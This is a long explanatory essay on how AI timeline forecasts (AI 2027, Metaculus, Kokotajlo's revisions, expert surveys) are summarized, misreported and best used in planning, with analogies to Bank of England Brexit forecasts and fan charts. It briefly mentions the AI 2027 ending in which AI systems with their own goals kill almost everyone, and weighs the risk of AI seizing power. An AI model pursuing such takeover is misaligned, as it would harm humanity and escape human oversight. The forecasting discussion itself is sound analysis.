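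In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the summary left out why many superforecasters expected an early win for AI, though it did not dispute the dates. These superforecasters had pointed out that the human score came from a single exercise in 2024, that AI systems now answer different questions, and that many of those questions concern weather, sport and financial data, where quick access to data helps. The full report included these reservations.

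Respondents also noted that developers enter many systems, so one may eventually pass by luck. If five systems take the test every two weeks, they make 260 attempts over two years. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 93%. A forecaster could therefore expect AI to pass the test by 2028 without expecting it to forecast better than the best people by then.

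The complaint is fair, within limits. The date is for a particular test, but calling the group that gave it "bullish" suggests an opinion about AI forecasting in general. Good Judgment does have a commercial reason to play down AI forecasters, and the summary did mention that people debated the result's significance.

### What Metaculus shows

Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into a full distribution. Ord's March 2026 essay for Forethought reproduces its AGI estimate, a very broad curve with a peak and a long right tail, the same general shape as Kokotajlo's. The essay also includes an 80,000 Hours chart that reduces the Metaculus forecasts to the average time remaining until AGI, which fell from about 50 years to about five within a five-year period. The chart shows that forecasts moved much earlier, but not how much uncertainty remained.

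Anyone who quotes "the Metaculus date" also needs to say which question it answers. In 2020, Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later worked on *AI 2027*, gave a median of 2041 on the site for "weakly general AI". He does not know what date he would have given for AGI, but thinks it would probably have been later.

### A scenario named after a year

Individual forecasters can describe their uncertainty in words, but people tend to remember the year. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would "most likely" come in 2026 or 2027. A month later he described a similar level of AI as arriving "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and "almost certainly no later than 2030". Anyone who noted only "2026 or 2027" would have missed the change from "most likely" to "possibly" and the 2030 limit, which he was much more confident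 about.

The best-known case is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which put the year in its title. It describes month by month how AI systems might automate programming, then AI research, and become far more capable than people within about a year. In one ending, companies and governments keep racing, and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, they slow down enough to keep control. US Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

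The introduction to *AI 2027* described its scenario as a "best guess" whose goal was "predictive accuracy", but also as one of many possible futures. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note saying that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians had been somewhat later. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the project began in early 2024. His median had moved later by the time the scenario came out, but, according to Lifland, the whole team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years, or close to it.

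Many reporters treated 2027 as a firm prediction. When the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, published later dates, several newspapers reported that its forecast had failed or that it had postponed the end of humanity. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) objected that *The Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* had implied that the group was once confident of 2027. *The Guardian*, the *Daily Mirror*, *The Independent* and *The Washington Post* also exaggerated the change by comparing the old mode with a new median or with a model's central output.

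Kokotajlo's figures show by how much. The table uses the middle of the year where he gave no month, and takes his new mode from the distribution that Ord reproduced.

| Comparison | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode with mode | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Median with median | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2.5 years |
| Old mode with new median | 2027 | December 2030 | about 3.5 years |

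The newspapers were right that his forecast had moved later. But they compared different summaries of it, which made the shift look about a year larger than the change in his median and more than two years larger than the change in his mode.

Some articles also attributed the date on the group's model website to Kokotajlo, but it came from Lifland's settings. It wasn't the median of Lifland's forecast either. The website ran the model once with every input set to its median, which can give a different result from running it many times with varied inputs and taking the median date. The difference can be large, as in the earlier example, where two stages each had a median of two years but a combined median of 22.

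The AI Futures Project accepted part of the blame because it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode prominently. It has since made Kokotajlo's settings the default on the website.

The first point in its history of Kokotajlo's medians, 2070 for the year 2018, is the group's guess. At the time, Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040, and the group thought this might imply a median of about 2070. If the yearly chance had stayed constant, the median would have been about 2061. Later points refer to different milestones, including a "point of no return" in 2020 and the automation of remote jobs in 2023. The general move towards earlier dates is clear, but the exact distance between two points on the chart may not mean much.

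### Why a detailed story is improbable

Even if 2027 had been the most likely year, the events in *AI 2027* would have been very unlikely to happen as written. If a story has five independent steps, each with a 60% chance, the chance that all five happen is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If the steps are linked, so that the first has a 60% chance and each later one has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance rises to 39%. *AI 2027* has far more than five steps, and adding a detail can never make a story more probable.

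Lifland told AXRP that the team had accepted this trade-off. They tried to choose the most likely outcome for the main questions, such as whether the AI systems would share human goals and how far governments would get involved, and then had to fill in details they knew were improbable. For example, Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the specific goals that the AI systems develop in the scenario.

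Choosing the most likely event at every point causes a different problem. Lifland imagined an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will leave it out, yet the chance of at least one such event over two years is about 52%. The story with no such events is still much more likely than any single story with exactly one in a named month, which has about a 1.5% chance, but it poorly represents what two years would probably be like. Lifland thinks the team should perhaps have included more extraordinary events, though critics would then have called each one far-fetched.

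There are good reasons to write such a scenario anyway. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare it to the US military's exercises about a war over Taiwan, which can reveal questions and connections that planners had overlooked. They say that working through the full sequence sometimes changed how likely they thought an event was. They also found it hard to write a plausible ending in which the world slowed AI development long enough to be confident of controlling AI, and Lifland considers that difficulty a useful finding. He also says that a story seems more real to readers than an abstract argument and gives critics something specific to dispute.

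That vividness helps explain both the scenario's success and the misunderstanding. Lifland said the team wrote a second ending partly because a single one might have made the scenario seem too confident. The two endings showed that the outcome was uncertain, but they split only after AI systems had begun to automate research, so they did not show uncertainty about the year.

Specific predictions are also easier to check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that speed, events two years into the story would take about three years to arrive. The estimate depends on how the predictions are summarized. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 65%, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo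 considered the last two figures less reliable, and raised their main estimate to about 75% in July when more data came in.

### How Kokotajlo's forecast changed during 2026

The distribution Ord reproduced in March peaks in 2028 and has a median of 2030 and a long tail. It forecasts the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which the AI Futures Project calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI. Ord imagined a policymaker summarising the forecast as "you have no idea when it will happen". He thought this summary undersold the forecast but was still much better than "four years". He also warned that if 2027 passed without incident, people might dismiss everyone associated with the date.

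Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast earlier several times.

| When | Milestone | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| January | TED-AI | Median of December 2030 |
| April | TED-AI | Median about a year and a half earlier |
| July | Full automation of AI research and development | Median at the end of 2028 |
| August | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| November | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027 |
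| November | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028, from the group |

In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explained that programming agents had improved faster than expected. The July figure comes from an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). A Superhuman AI Researcher is a system good enough that a company would choose it alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. It should come before TED-AI, so comparing January's 2030 with August's 2028 would overstate how far the forecast had moved.

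In August the AI Futures Project also changed the conditions on its forecasts, announcing that its dates now assumed AI would advance as fast as technically possible. Its earlier documents had implied that the dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but the group admitted that it had barely considered them and that some members had assumed there would be none. This change can matter even for near dates. If someone gives a milestone a 60% chance in 2027 without a slowdown, and sees a 20% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, the overall chance is 48%, which makes the milestone slightly less likely than not.

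The August update also reported that three ways of estimating when AI would automate programming gave similar dates. They were based on the length of tasks AI could complete, how much AI sped up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. The agreement made the group somewhat more confident. But all three fed into the same larger model, so their agreement could not rule out an error in the parts they shared.

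Within three months, new estimates put the speed-up from AI well above what that model had predicted. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put events five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

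Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate. In those futures, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. The dates were later when the futures also had to match an estimate of a smaller speed-up in May, and simpler methods gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. All the authors now think the milestone will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The 35–65% range for the probability of TED-AI before 2028 presumably covers their separate forecasts, and it means that even people who expect AI unusually soon see a substantial chance of a later date.

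Their post is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The text includes the condition, the range and the competing estimates, but the title has only the year, and this time the authors chose the title themselves.

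## What goes wrong when plans rest on one date

A single date is sometimes enough for choosing a policy, a research programme or a career. If a plan's value changes by the same amount for each extra year that AI takes to arrive, its value at the mean date equals its average value over all the possible dates. That is why 18 years was the right figure for pricing a yearly payment that stops when AI arrives. The mean is also the best date to plan for if the loss grows with the square of the gap between the planned date and the actual one. In the running example, the best plan would then be one for 2045, even though AI can't arrive in that year.

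Planners don't need a date if the same choice is best no matter when AI arrives. For example, if a law requiring companies to report serious AI accidents would be worth having whether AI arrives in 2030 or 2060, a government can pass it without deciding which date is more likely.

Other decisions need only one number, but a different one from the mean or the median. Suppose a government wants an emergency system ready when AI arrives. Each year the system is early costs 1 in upkeep, and each year it is late costs 9 in damage. The best completion date is then the 10% quantile of the arrival date, for the same reason that reporting a quantile gives the best expected pinball score. In the running example, that date is October 2028, with an expected cost of about 17. Finishing in 2045 would have an expected cost of 75.

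AI policy choices often fit none of these cases. Many projects are worth nothing if they finish after AI arrives, so their value drops suddenly rather than changing steadily with the date. The best choice can also change completely depending on the date. In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an August 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Toby Ord compares the problem to a town beside a volcano. Some experts think it could erupt within a year, and others think it will take ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan if the eruption comes within a year, because there is no time to build earthworks to divert the lava, but if it comes in ten years, residents will regret not having built them. A mayor who planned for an eruption in five years might have neither the evacuation plan nor the earthworks ready if the volcano erupted next year.

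### Splitting effort between two routes

Suppose an organisation in the running example must divide its effort between preparing for the fast route and the slow one. If it puts a share *s* into the fast route, its payoff is 10√*s* when AI arrives by that route and 10√(1 − *s*) when AI arrives by the slow one. The square roots represent diminishing returns, so the first half of the effort achieves more than the second. The organisation could instead make one plan for 2045, the mean date. That plan yields 0 on the fast route, because it is too late, and 3 on the slow route, because it is at least ten years out of date when AI arrives.

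| Plan | Payoff, fast route | Payoff, slow route | Average | Average if the fast payoff doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All effort on the fast route | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 80% on the fast route | 8.9 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 11.2 |
| Even split | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 10.6 |
| All effort on the slow route | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Plan for 2045 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The even split is best, and the plan for 2045 is worse than putting everything into either route. Planning with the whole distribution instead of a single value raises the expected value by about 5.6, from 1.5 for the 2045 plan to 7.1 for the even split. Decision analysts call this gain the expected value of including uncertainty.

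If preparation is worth twice as much on the fast route, the best share for that route rises to 80%, although its probability is still 50%. In this example, the best ratio of effort between the routes is the square of the ratio of probability times payoff, so doubling the payoff on one route justifies four times as much effort there as on the other. A planner therefore needs to know the payoff on each route as well as its probability.

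The best split changes smoothly as beliefs change. When the probability of the fast route falls from 55% to 45%, the median date becomes 24 years later, but the best share for the fast route falls only from 60% to 40%. An organisation that followed the median would switch entirely from the fast route to the other.

More precise probabilities also matter less once a plan covers both routes. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* sets up a way to measure this for spending on AI risk. A planner divides their belief between two models of AI timelines, and the measure is how much better their spending would be if further thought changed the weights. In the running example, if further thought put the chance of the fast route at 55%, changing from an even split to the new best split would raise the average payoff by only 0.04.

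This argument depends on diminishing returns. If each unit of effort achieved the same amount, every split would average 5, and a slightly higher payoff on one route would justify putting everything there. If returns increased with effort, so that the payoffs were 10*s*² and 10(1 − *s*)², an even split would average only 2.5 and specialising would average 5. One person choosing a career often faces increasing returns, because half a medical degree is worth less than half as much as a whole one. A government or a large funder is more likely to face diminishing returns. A community can therefore spread its effort over many dates while most of its members each prepare for one.

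### Ord's advice for planners

In his essay for Forethought, Ord split Kokotajlo's forecast distribution into US presidential terms. The most likely term had only a 35% chance, so a planner who prepared for that term alone would have a 65% chance of having the wrong plan. Kokotajlo's forecast has since moved earlier, but Ord said in the interview that its central 80% still ran from nine months to 14 years ahead.

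The arrival date matters because the world would be different at each one. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, Ord expects the president, leading companies and technology to be much the same as today. By 2035, he thinks, other companies or national projects might lead AI development, China might have invaded Taiwan, and unemployment might have made voters hostile to AI. A European project to rival American AI would be pointless if transformative AI were two years away, but could be the most important project of all if it were ten years away.

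Ord recommends hedging against early arrival, giving it somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, because it would come when people are least prepared. He thinks governments, academics and civil society hedge far too little. He suspects that people already working on AI risk have gone past hedging and are betting on early arrival, though he admits that nobody knows exactly how they divide their effort.

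His main example is writing a book, which he estimates takes about five years from the first idea to having a real effect. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving by then, so a book keeps about 80% of its value. A long project that would achieve ten times as much as a quick one would still achieve eight times as much after this discount.

The same arithmetic applies to people who expect AI sooner. If a project has a chance *q* of coming too late, it has to be at least 1/(1 − *q*) times as good as an alternative that brings its benefits immediately. At Ord's 20%, that is 1.25 times. The AI Futures Project's November figures went as high as a 65% chance of AI that surpasses top experts before 2028. For someone who holds that estimate, a five-year project would have to be almost three times as good, and probably more, since AI could also arrive between 2028 and the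 end of the project.

Ord says it is not that uncommon for a career or project to have ten times the impact of the quick options. He cites Giving What We Can, a charity he co-founded in 2009 that has persuaded more than 10,000 people to pledge part of their income, and the academic field of AI governance, which barely existed ten years ago. But both are successes that had the time they needed, so they don't show what long projects usually achieve. Overall, he guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time once they allow for AI arriving first.

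He also thinks people avoid long projects because they imagine how foolish they would feel if AI arrived while the publisher was still typesetting the book. That regret would be real, but it is a poor guide to which project does the most good on average. Wiblin added that even a 50% discount is small compared with the differences between projects, and Ord agreed.

Uncertainty can also become an excuse. Ord worries that a minister who hears that experts disagree will pick the most convenient credible date, like a mayor who ignores a 20% chance of an eruption next year.

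### Whether early arrival deserves most of the effort

In the interview, Wiblin put to Ord an objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who accepted much of Ord's essay but argued that most people should still focus on short timelines. Greenblatt gives a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He thinks each person's work matters more if AI comes soon, because fewer people will have worked on the problem, the danger will be greater, and it is easier to make concrete plans for a world much like today's. He also expects work aimed at short timelines to be useful on long ones, but less so the other way around.

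The carry-over argument could be decisive if he is right about how much effort carries over. Suppose that in the effort-splitting example 20% of the effort spent on the fast route also counts towards the slow one, and nothing carries over the other way. The best share of effort for the fast route then rises from 50% to 69%. If about 38% or more carries over, the organisation should put all its effort into the fast route. If the same fraction carries over in both directions, an even split is best again. Nobody has measured these fractions for real AI safety work.

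Some preparations for AI arriving early could also do harm if it arrives late. Ord gives the example of companies and campaigners who compromise their principles to please whoever is in power now.

Ord agreed with most of Greenblatt's points and said he had perhaps concentrated too much on the risk of finishing late, but he argued that the points don't apply equally to everyone. For example, he said that someone with a 50% chance of reaching a senior government post on AI by 2035 may do best to pursue it. He also thinks it would be a mistake to ask the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to abandon his long-term search for AI designs with stronger safety guarantees. Ord said Greenblatt was right to work on short timelines. They still disagree about what share of people resemble Greenblatt rather than Bengio.

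#### Should a student take a master's degree?

*Timelines to what?*, a post on the funder Coefficient Giving's blog Multiplier, compares two career options. A student could start a policy job in January 2027, or spend two years on a master's degree and then have 40% more impact each year. The degree stops making a difference after 2036. If the student plans for AI to arrive at the median date, the end of 2033, the options tie, because seven years of ordinary work equal five years at 1.4 times the impact. If the student uses a distribution of arrival dates instead, the degree comes out slightly ahead.

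The post then argues that planners should ask when the most important decisions about AI will happen, not when AI will reach some level of ability. Many of those decisions could come years before or after the milestone a forecast describes. Greenblatt assigned 15% of the importance to the years before 2029, 25% to 2029–2032, 20% to 2033–2036 and 40% to later years. The last step adjusts for leverage, which is how much one person's work can change the outcome. Work before 2029 counts three times as much as work in 2029–2036, and work after 2036 counts a third as much. Rescaled to total 100%, the four periods' shares are 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%.

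| What the student counts up to the end of 2036 | Start work now | Degree first |
|---|---|---|
| Years before the median date | 7 | 7 |
| Share of important decisions | 60 | 63 |
| The same, adjusted for leverage | 87 | 60 |

According to the post, its leverage figures may be "totally wrong", since they come from a 2024 staff survey that asked a slightly different question. But the result doesn't depend on a factor of three, because with the other numbers unchanged, the degree loses if work before 2029 counts more than 1.2 times as much as work in the following eight years. The 40% improvement in the student's yearly impact matters more. With the leverage figures as given, the degree would win only if it roughly doubled that impact. A project with ten times the impact would easily pass that test, so the example is compatible with Ord's advice.

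Many forecasts give the date when companies could build transformative AI if nothing stopped them, but Ord thinks most people need the date when it will actually exist. If a treaty delays AI until after 2035, researchers gain time to develop safer methods, which someone who had planned around the earlier technical date would have neglected. Wiblin replied that the technical date is still the deadline for agreeing on whether to go ahead. Both are right about different tasks, so a group negotiating a treaty may need a different forecast from a group doing safety research.

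#### The case for later dates

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, considers full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They accept that the risk of AI seizing power is more neglected and probably greater if automation comes early. But later dates give people more time to learn, recruit and raise money. The effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year, and if that continued, its resources would be two to six times as large after eight years.

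They add that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. They estimated the chance of a good future by multiplying the chances of avoiding several other failures, such as a small group seizing power or a catastrophic war. Both authors found the 2035 future best, and 30% to 50% more valuable than the 2027 one. Lowering the takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as lowering it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

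Taylor and MacAskill think experienced researchers and policymakers can probably meet that condition, so they should focus on early dates. Funders should focus on dates nearer 2035, because nobody could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on safety by 2027. People working to improve a future in which humans keep control should tentatively plan for around 2045.

MacAskill's estimate of the value of the 2027 future was about a fifth of Taylor's, and both say that the order could easily have changed if they had made their estimates on a different day. Their advice to different groups depends less on those numbers because, whatever the future is worth, a researcher can start work tomorrow, while a large fund needs years to find good uses for its money.

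#### Whether timelines should guide strategy at all

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think people spend too much time on timelines. They think the risk is already high and close enough to justify action, and that a plan is too fragile to pursue if it changes with every new forecast. They also see people abandon promising projects that would peak in 2029, then spend months looking for something quicker and find something worse. Those people treat the median forecast as a deadline and ignore what the project would achieve before then and the even chance that AI arrives later.

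The complaint about deadlines is correct, and Ord makes it too. The broader argument works only where the same action is best at every plausible date. A pause may come close to meeting that condition, since its supporters would want one whether AI were three years away or fifteen. But how they should campaign for it still depends on the date. With three years they might do best to lobby the officials already in power, while with fifteen they could build a mass movement or help sympathetic candidates rise through local politics. Forecasts can also persuade busy officials that the problem is urgent.

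### Plans that leaned on one horizon

Governments and companies rarely publish the AI date behind a plan, so it is hard to check what followed. Ord suggests the US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China as one case. According to his essay, the White House considered the risk that they would push China to build its own chip industry, but focused on shorter timelines. China would have little time to catch up if AI arrived soon, but it would have had 13 years if AI arrived in 2035.

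Ord's claim that the policy may well have backfired by then is a forecast. He also cites no document showing how officials weighed the dates. Even if he is right about their reasoning, the restrictions could have been a sensible choice. If such a policy is worth 6 on the fast route and −4 on the slow one, and the two are equally likely, it gains 1 on average. But it would be a mistake to adopt the policy and do nothing about the slow route, where it makes things worse.

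In its 2024 survey, Coefficient Giving, a funder, considered several periods instead of one date. But the master's degree post is one author's argument, not a grant-making policy, and it does not report any grants that changed because of the survey.

Ord was unsure whether to write *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's survival, because he thought artificial general intelligence might arrive too soon. He wrote it anyway, and says that many people who now work on those threats have told him it inspired them. After it came out, he believed for a while that there was no time for another book, but he now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

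### The value of waiting, and its limits

An organisation that learned the route before dividing its effort could put all of it in the right place and get a payoff of 10 every time. An even split gets 7.1, so the information would be worth about 2.9. Waiting can therefore be valuable, as it was for the government that could hold back a costly precaution until it knew the route.

But in the running example, the organisation may find out that it is on the fast route only when AI arrives, which is too late to prepare. If nothing has happened by 2032, it knows it is on the slow route and has decades to prepare. Waiting for certainty therefore yields 0 on the fast route and 10 on the slow one, for an average of 5, the same as betting everything on the slow route.

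An early warning helps if it leaves enough time. Suppose a reliable sign of the fast route appears before AI arrives, and an organisation that has waited can still get a fraction *e* of the full payoff. The average payoff from waiting is then 5 + 5*e*, which beats an even split only if *e* is above about 41%. Ord doubts that a warning would leave that much time. He expects the uncertainty to last until events are under way, when only hasty and crude responses will be possible.

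Partial evidence does arrive earlier, as the AI Futures Project's repeated revisions during 2026 show. Planners can use it if they decide in advance what they will do when certain signs appear. In Ord's volcano example, for instance, the evacuation plan takes few resources to prepare, and residents don't have to leave until they see signs of an eruption.

Saving money is another way to hedge. An organisation can spend half its budget on the fast route now and keep the rest until 2032, which amounts to an even split. If the savings double by then, it should spend only a third now, and its average payoff rises to 8.7. This supports a common argument for doing urgent work before preparing for the slow route.

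However, some work takes years, and more money later can't make up for a late start. Taylor and MacAskill point out that some work for long timelines suffers if it is postponed. Ord gives Bengio's research as an example. If governments become willing to delay superintelligence in the 2030s, a credible safer method would make the delay more attractive, because they could still expect AI's benefits later. Without one, they might think they had to choose between accepting the danger and giving up the benefits forever. Researchers would have to start on that method years before anyone knew whether governments wanted a delay.

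AI companies also plan to wait. They say that when AI begins to automate AI research, they will redirect much of its labour to making AI safe. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Ajeya Cotra about this plan, noted that no company had committed to a particular share. The companies would have to make the change just when competition gave them the strongest reason to keep AI working on new capabilities.

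## What to report in place of one number

An organisation can divide its effort between a fast route and a slow one only if its forecast shows both. A mean of 2045 doesn't, and neither does the range that people usually report instead. The 25% and 75% points in the running example are 2030 and 2060, so the forecaster could correctly report a 50% chance of arrival between those dates. But the forecaster gives no probability to 23 of those 30 years, and the range leaves out 2028 and 2029, which are among the most probable years. A wider range still hides the gap. The 10% and 90% points are October 2028 and the start of 2063, so the report would be "80% likely between 2028 and 2063".

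The table shows what the forecaster could report in other formats. All dates are the starts of years.

| Format | Report in the running example | Does the gap show? |
|---|---|---|
| 25% and 75% points | "A 50% chance of arrival between 2030 and 2060" | No |
| Range in two parts | "Between 2028 and 2032, or between 2055 and 2065" | Yes, but not how likely each part is |
| Chance by each decision date | "25% by 2030, 50% by 2035, 50% by 2050, 100% by 2065" | Yes, from 2035 to 2050 |
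| Cumulative curve | A line that climbs to 50% by 2032, stays level until 2055 and reaches 100% in 2065 | Yes, to readers who know what a level line means |
| Chance of each route, with dates | "50% that present methods are nearly enough and AI arrives in 2028–2032; 50% that an obstacle takes decades to clear and AI arrives in 2055–2065" | Yes, with the reason for it |

Like survey questions, probabilities by date can hide the gap if the dates are badly chosen. A forecaster who knows where the gap is can avoid this by choosing two dates inside it.

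Dates linked to decisions are also easy to use. A minister considering a research programme that would finish at the end of 2034 needs to know the chance that AI arrives first, which is 50%. This probability changes only as much as the forecaster's belief in the fast route does, whereas the median can jump by decades.

A curve for a whole panel can include a band showing where the middle half of its members' estimates fall. Suppose the panel's average curve is the one in the table. If every member holds the two-peaked belief, the band has no width. If half are certain of the fast route and half of the slow one, the band stretches from 0% to 100% throughout the gap between the peaks. The curve is the same in both cases, so readers need the band to see whether the experts disagree.

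Reporting the routes separately gives readers the most information, including what evidence would change the forecast. It also leaves room for a third line, such as "10% that it never arrives". But it suits only forecasters who think in terms of routes. Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each drew one peak with a long tail, and an ordinary range for that shape doesn't include a gap of unlikely years between two peaks. Giving the probability of arrival by each of several dates works for both shapes, so it is the safest default for a short report.

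### Two formats already in use

Adamczewski proposes wordings of three lengths for the ESPAI results. In the longest, the median expert gives a 20% chance by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103, that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible. It also includes the range for the middle half of experts, which was 1% to 60% for 2048 and 25% to 100% for 2103. A shorter version keeps only the two dates and their probabilities. The shortest describes full automation as "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103". He urges people to avoid reporting only the 50% year if they can, and adds that rounding the dates to 2050 and 2100 would lose nothing.

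The shortest version leaves out too much. Readers can't tell that 40% of the probability lies outside the range, or that half of that falls before 2048, which matters a great deal to anyone preparing for early arrival. The middle version includes this information and is only a few words longer.

Even the longest version does not show that the FAOL answers for 2080 and 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%. A middle half running from 25% to 100% would also fit opinions spread evenly over that range. Adding the shares of respondents below 10% and above 90% would distinguish clustered answers from evenly spread ones. Adamczewski also acknowledges that "the median expert thinks" is a simplification, because the survey never asked anyone directly about 2048 or 2103. He notes that purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than divided, because answers depend so heavily on wording.

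Murphy and colleagues report the spread of LEAP forecasts in three ways. They show how far experts' medians differ, and warn that the ranges of these medians are not confidence intervals. They also report the quartiles of experts' own forecasts. For the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the typical expert's 25th percentile was 9%, which means that expert saw a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9%. Finally, they publish a distribution that pools the experts' forecasts.

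None of the three would reliably reveal a gap. If every panelist held the two-peaked belief and entered 2045 as a median, the spread of medians would show agreement on a year they all consider impossible. The quartiles would look like an ordinary wide range. The pooled distribution could show two peaks if half the panel expected one route and half expected the other. It would not if each panelist were unsure which route to expect, because the fitted curves would already have filled the gap.

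### An average of possible Brexits

The Bank of England faced a similar problem before the UK left the European Union, when it had to forecast the economy without knowing what trade terms the two sides would agree. In *Prospects for inflation*, part of its November 2018 report, the Bank assumed a smooth adjustment to "the average of a range of possible outcomes", as it had in earlier reports.

In *BOE Using Unrealisable Brexit Forecast*, Robinson interviewed Garry Young in 2018, a critic of this approach and former Bank adviser who had moved to the National Institute of Economic and Social Research. Young objected that "the final outcome will be one thing or another and not a mixture". The possibilities ranged from World Trade Organisation rules to staying in the single market, as Norway does. Young's institute based its forecasts on the most likely outcome, and also compared the government's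 preferred deal with a softer Brexit. He recognised that averaging had a political advantage, since the Bank didn't have to endorse an assumption that some politicians would hate.

In the Bank of England's *Opening Remarks by the Governor* (2019), Mark Carney told reporters that an average of different outcomes "is not the same as a specific deal". He also described how the forecast would change under other conditions. For example, annual growth could be about half a percentage point higher if uncertainty about Brexit cleared faster than the Bank assumed.

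The Bank of England's *Prospects for inflation* (2019) describes a further problem with the August 2019 forecast. The forecast still assumed a smooth Brexit, but it used market prices for the pound and interest rates, which reflected traders' growing fear of leaving without a deal. A deal would probably raise both, so the forecast combined a smooth exit with prices that a smooth exit would probably change. The Bank estimated that more consistent prices would lower its inflation forecast for the end of the period, which stood at 2.4%.

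Averaging was defensible for setting interest rates, because the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee makes eight decisions a year and could adjust once it knew the terms. The average was much less useful to a company deciding whether to hire customs staff, because the company needed to know how likely the UK was to need customs checks.

### Fan charts and what readers make of them

The Bank also published fan charts, which surround a central forecast with shaded bands that widen over time, each covering a stated probability. In 2023 it asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024), recommended eliminating the charts. The Bank based the charts' width on its past forecast errors, but the committee then used judgement to adjust the width and tilt.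 Bernanke found little or no analysis behind these adjustments and thought they gave a false sense of precision. Most of the journalists and market participants he interviewed also thought the charts communicated little.

He wanted to replace them with a regular section on uncertainty that covered the Bank's record of errors and the main risks. He also recommended publishing selected scenarios beside the central forecast and giving that forecast less prominence. The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all 12 of his recommendations.

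*Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, points out that fan charts cannot capture distributions with several peaks, a problem Bernanke's objections did not cover. In 2020, for instance, the economic outlook depended on whether a COVID-19 vaccine would arrive in time, and a chart centred on the average of the two cases could have been a poor guide to either.

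Bernanke also advised forecasters who doubt an assumption behind their forecast to attach warnings "sufficient to penetrate media coverage". In August 2022 the Bank forecast high inflation and a long recession, partly because its rules required it to assume that the government would not help households with energy bills, although almost everyone expected it to. His advice applies directly to AI forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown.

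#### Experiments with forecast charts

McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026), in *Anchors aweigh?*, tested how well people understand such charts. They showed invented inflation forecasts to 300 members of the UK public and 75 experts, including central bank staff, financial journalists and economics students. Each participant saw five charts in different formats and could earn a bonus for correct answers. The table gives the estimated results for the public.

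| Chart | Identified the most likely value | Gave the right probability for a stated range |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | 80% | Chart does not show it |
| Fan chart | 79% | 50% |
| 99% range | 81% | 17% |
| Box plot | 74% | 42% |
| Speedometer-style dial | 86% | 42% |
| Dots for nine forecasters' best guesses | 78% | Chart does not show it |

Fan charts conveyed probabilities best, but only half the public answered correctly, compared with about 80% of the experts. The 17% for plain ranges is probably too low, because the scoring counted some defensible answers as wrong.

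People found the single line the easiest format, but half the public thought it showed little uncertainty, when it gave no information about uncertainty. Many made the same mistake with the dots, which show disagreement between forecasters. This is a reason to label the spread of LEAP's medians carefully.

A second experiment, with about 1,600 observations, tested how people respond when a forecast turns out wrong. People saw 12 years of inflation data and made their own predictions. They then saw a central bank's forecast, either as a single line or as a fan chart, and later learned that inflation had missed it. Before the miss, people who saw the single line predicted inflation about 0.03 percentage points closer to the bank's forecast. After a large miss in which inflation rose away from the level where the bank expected it to settle, those who had seen the fan chart stayed about 0.25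 points closer. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the bank issued a new forecast.

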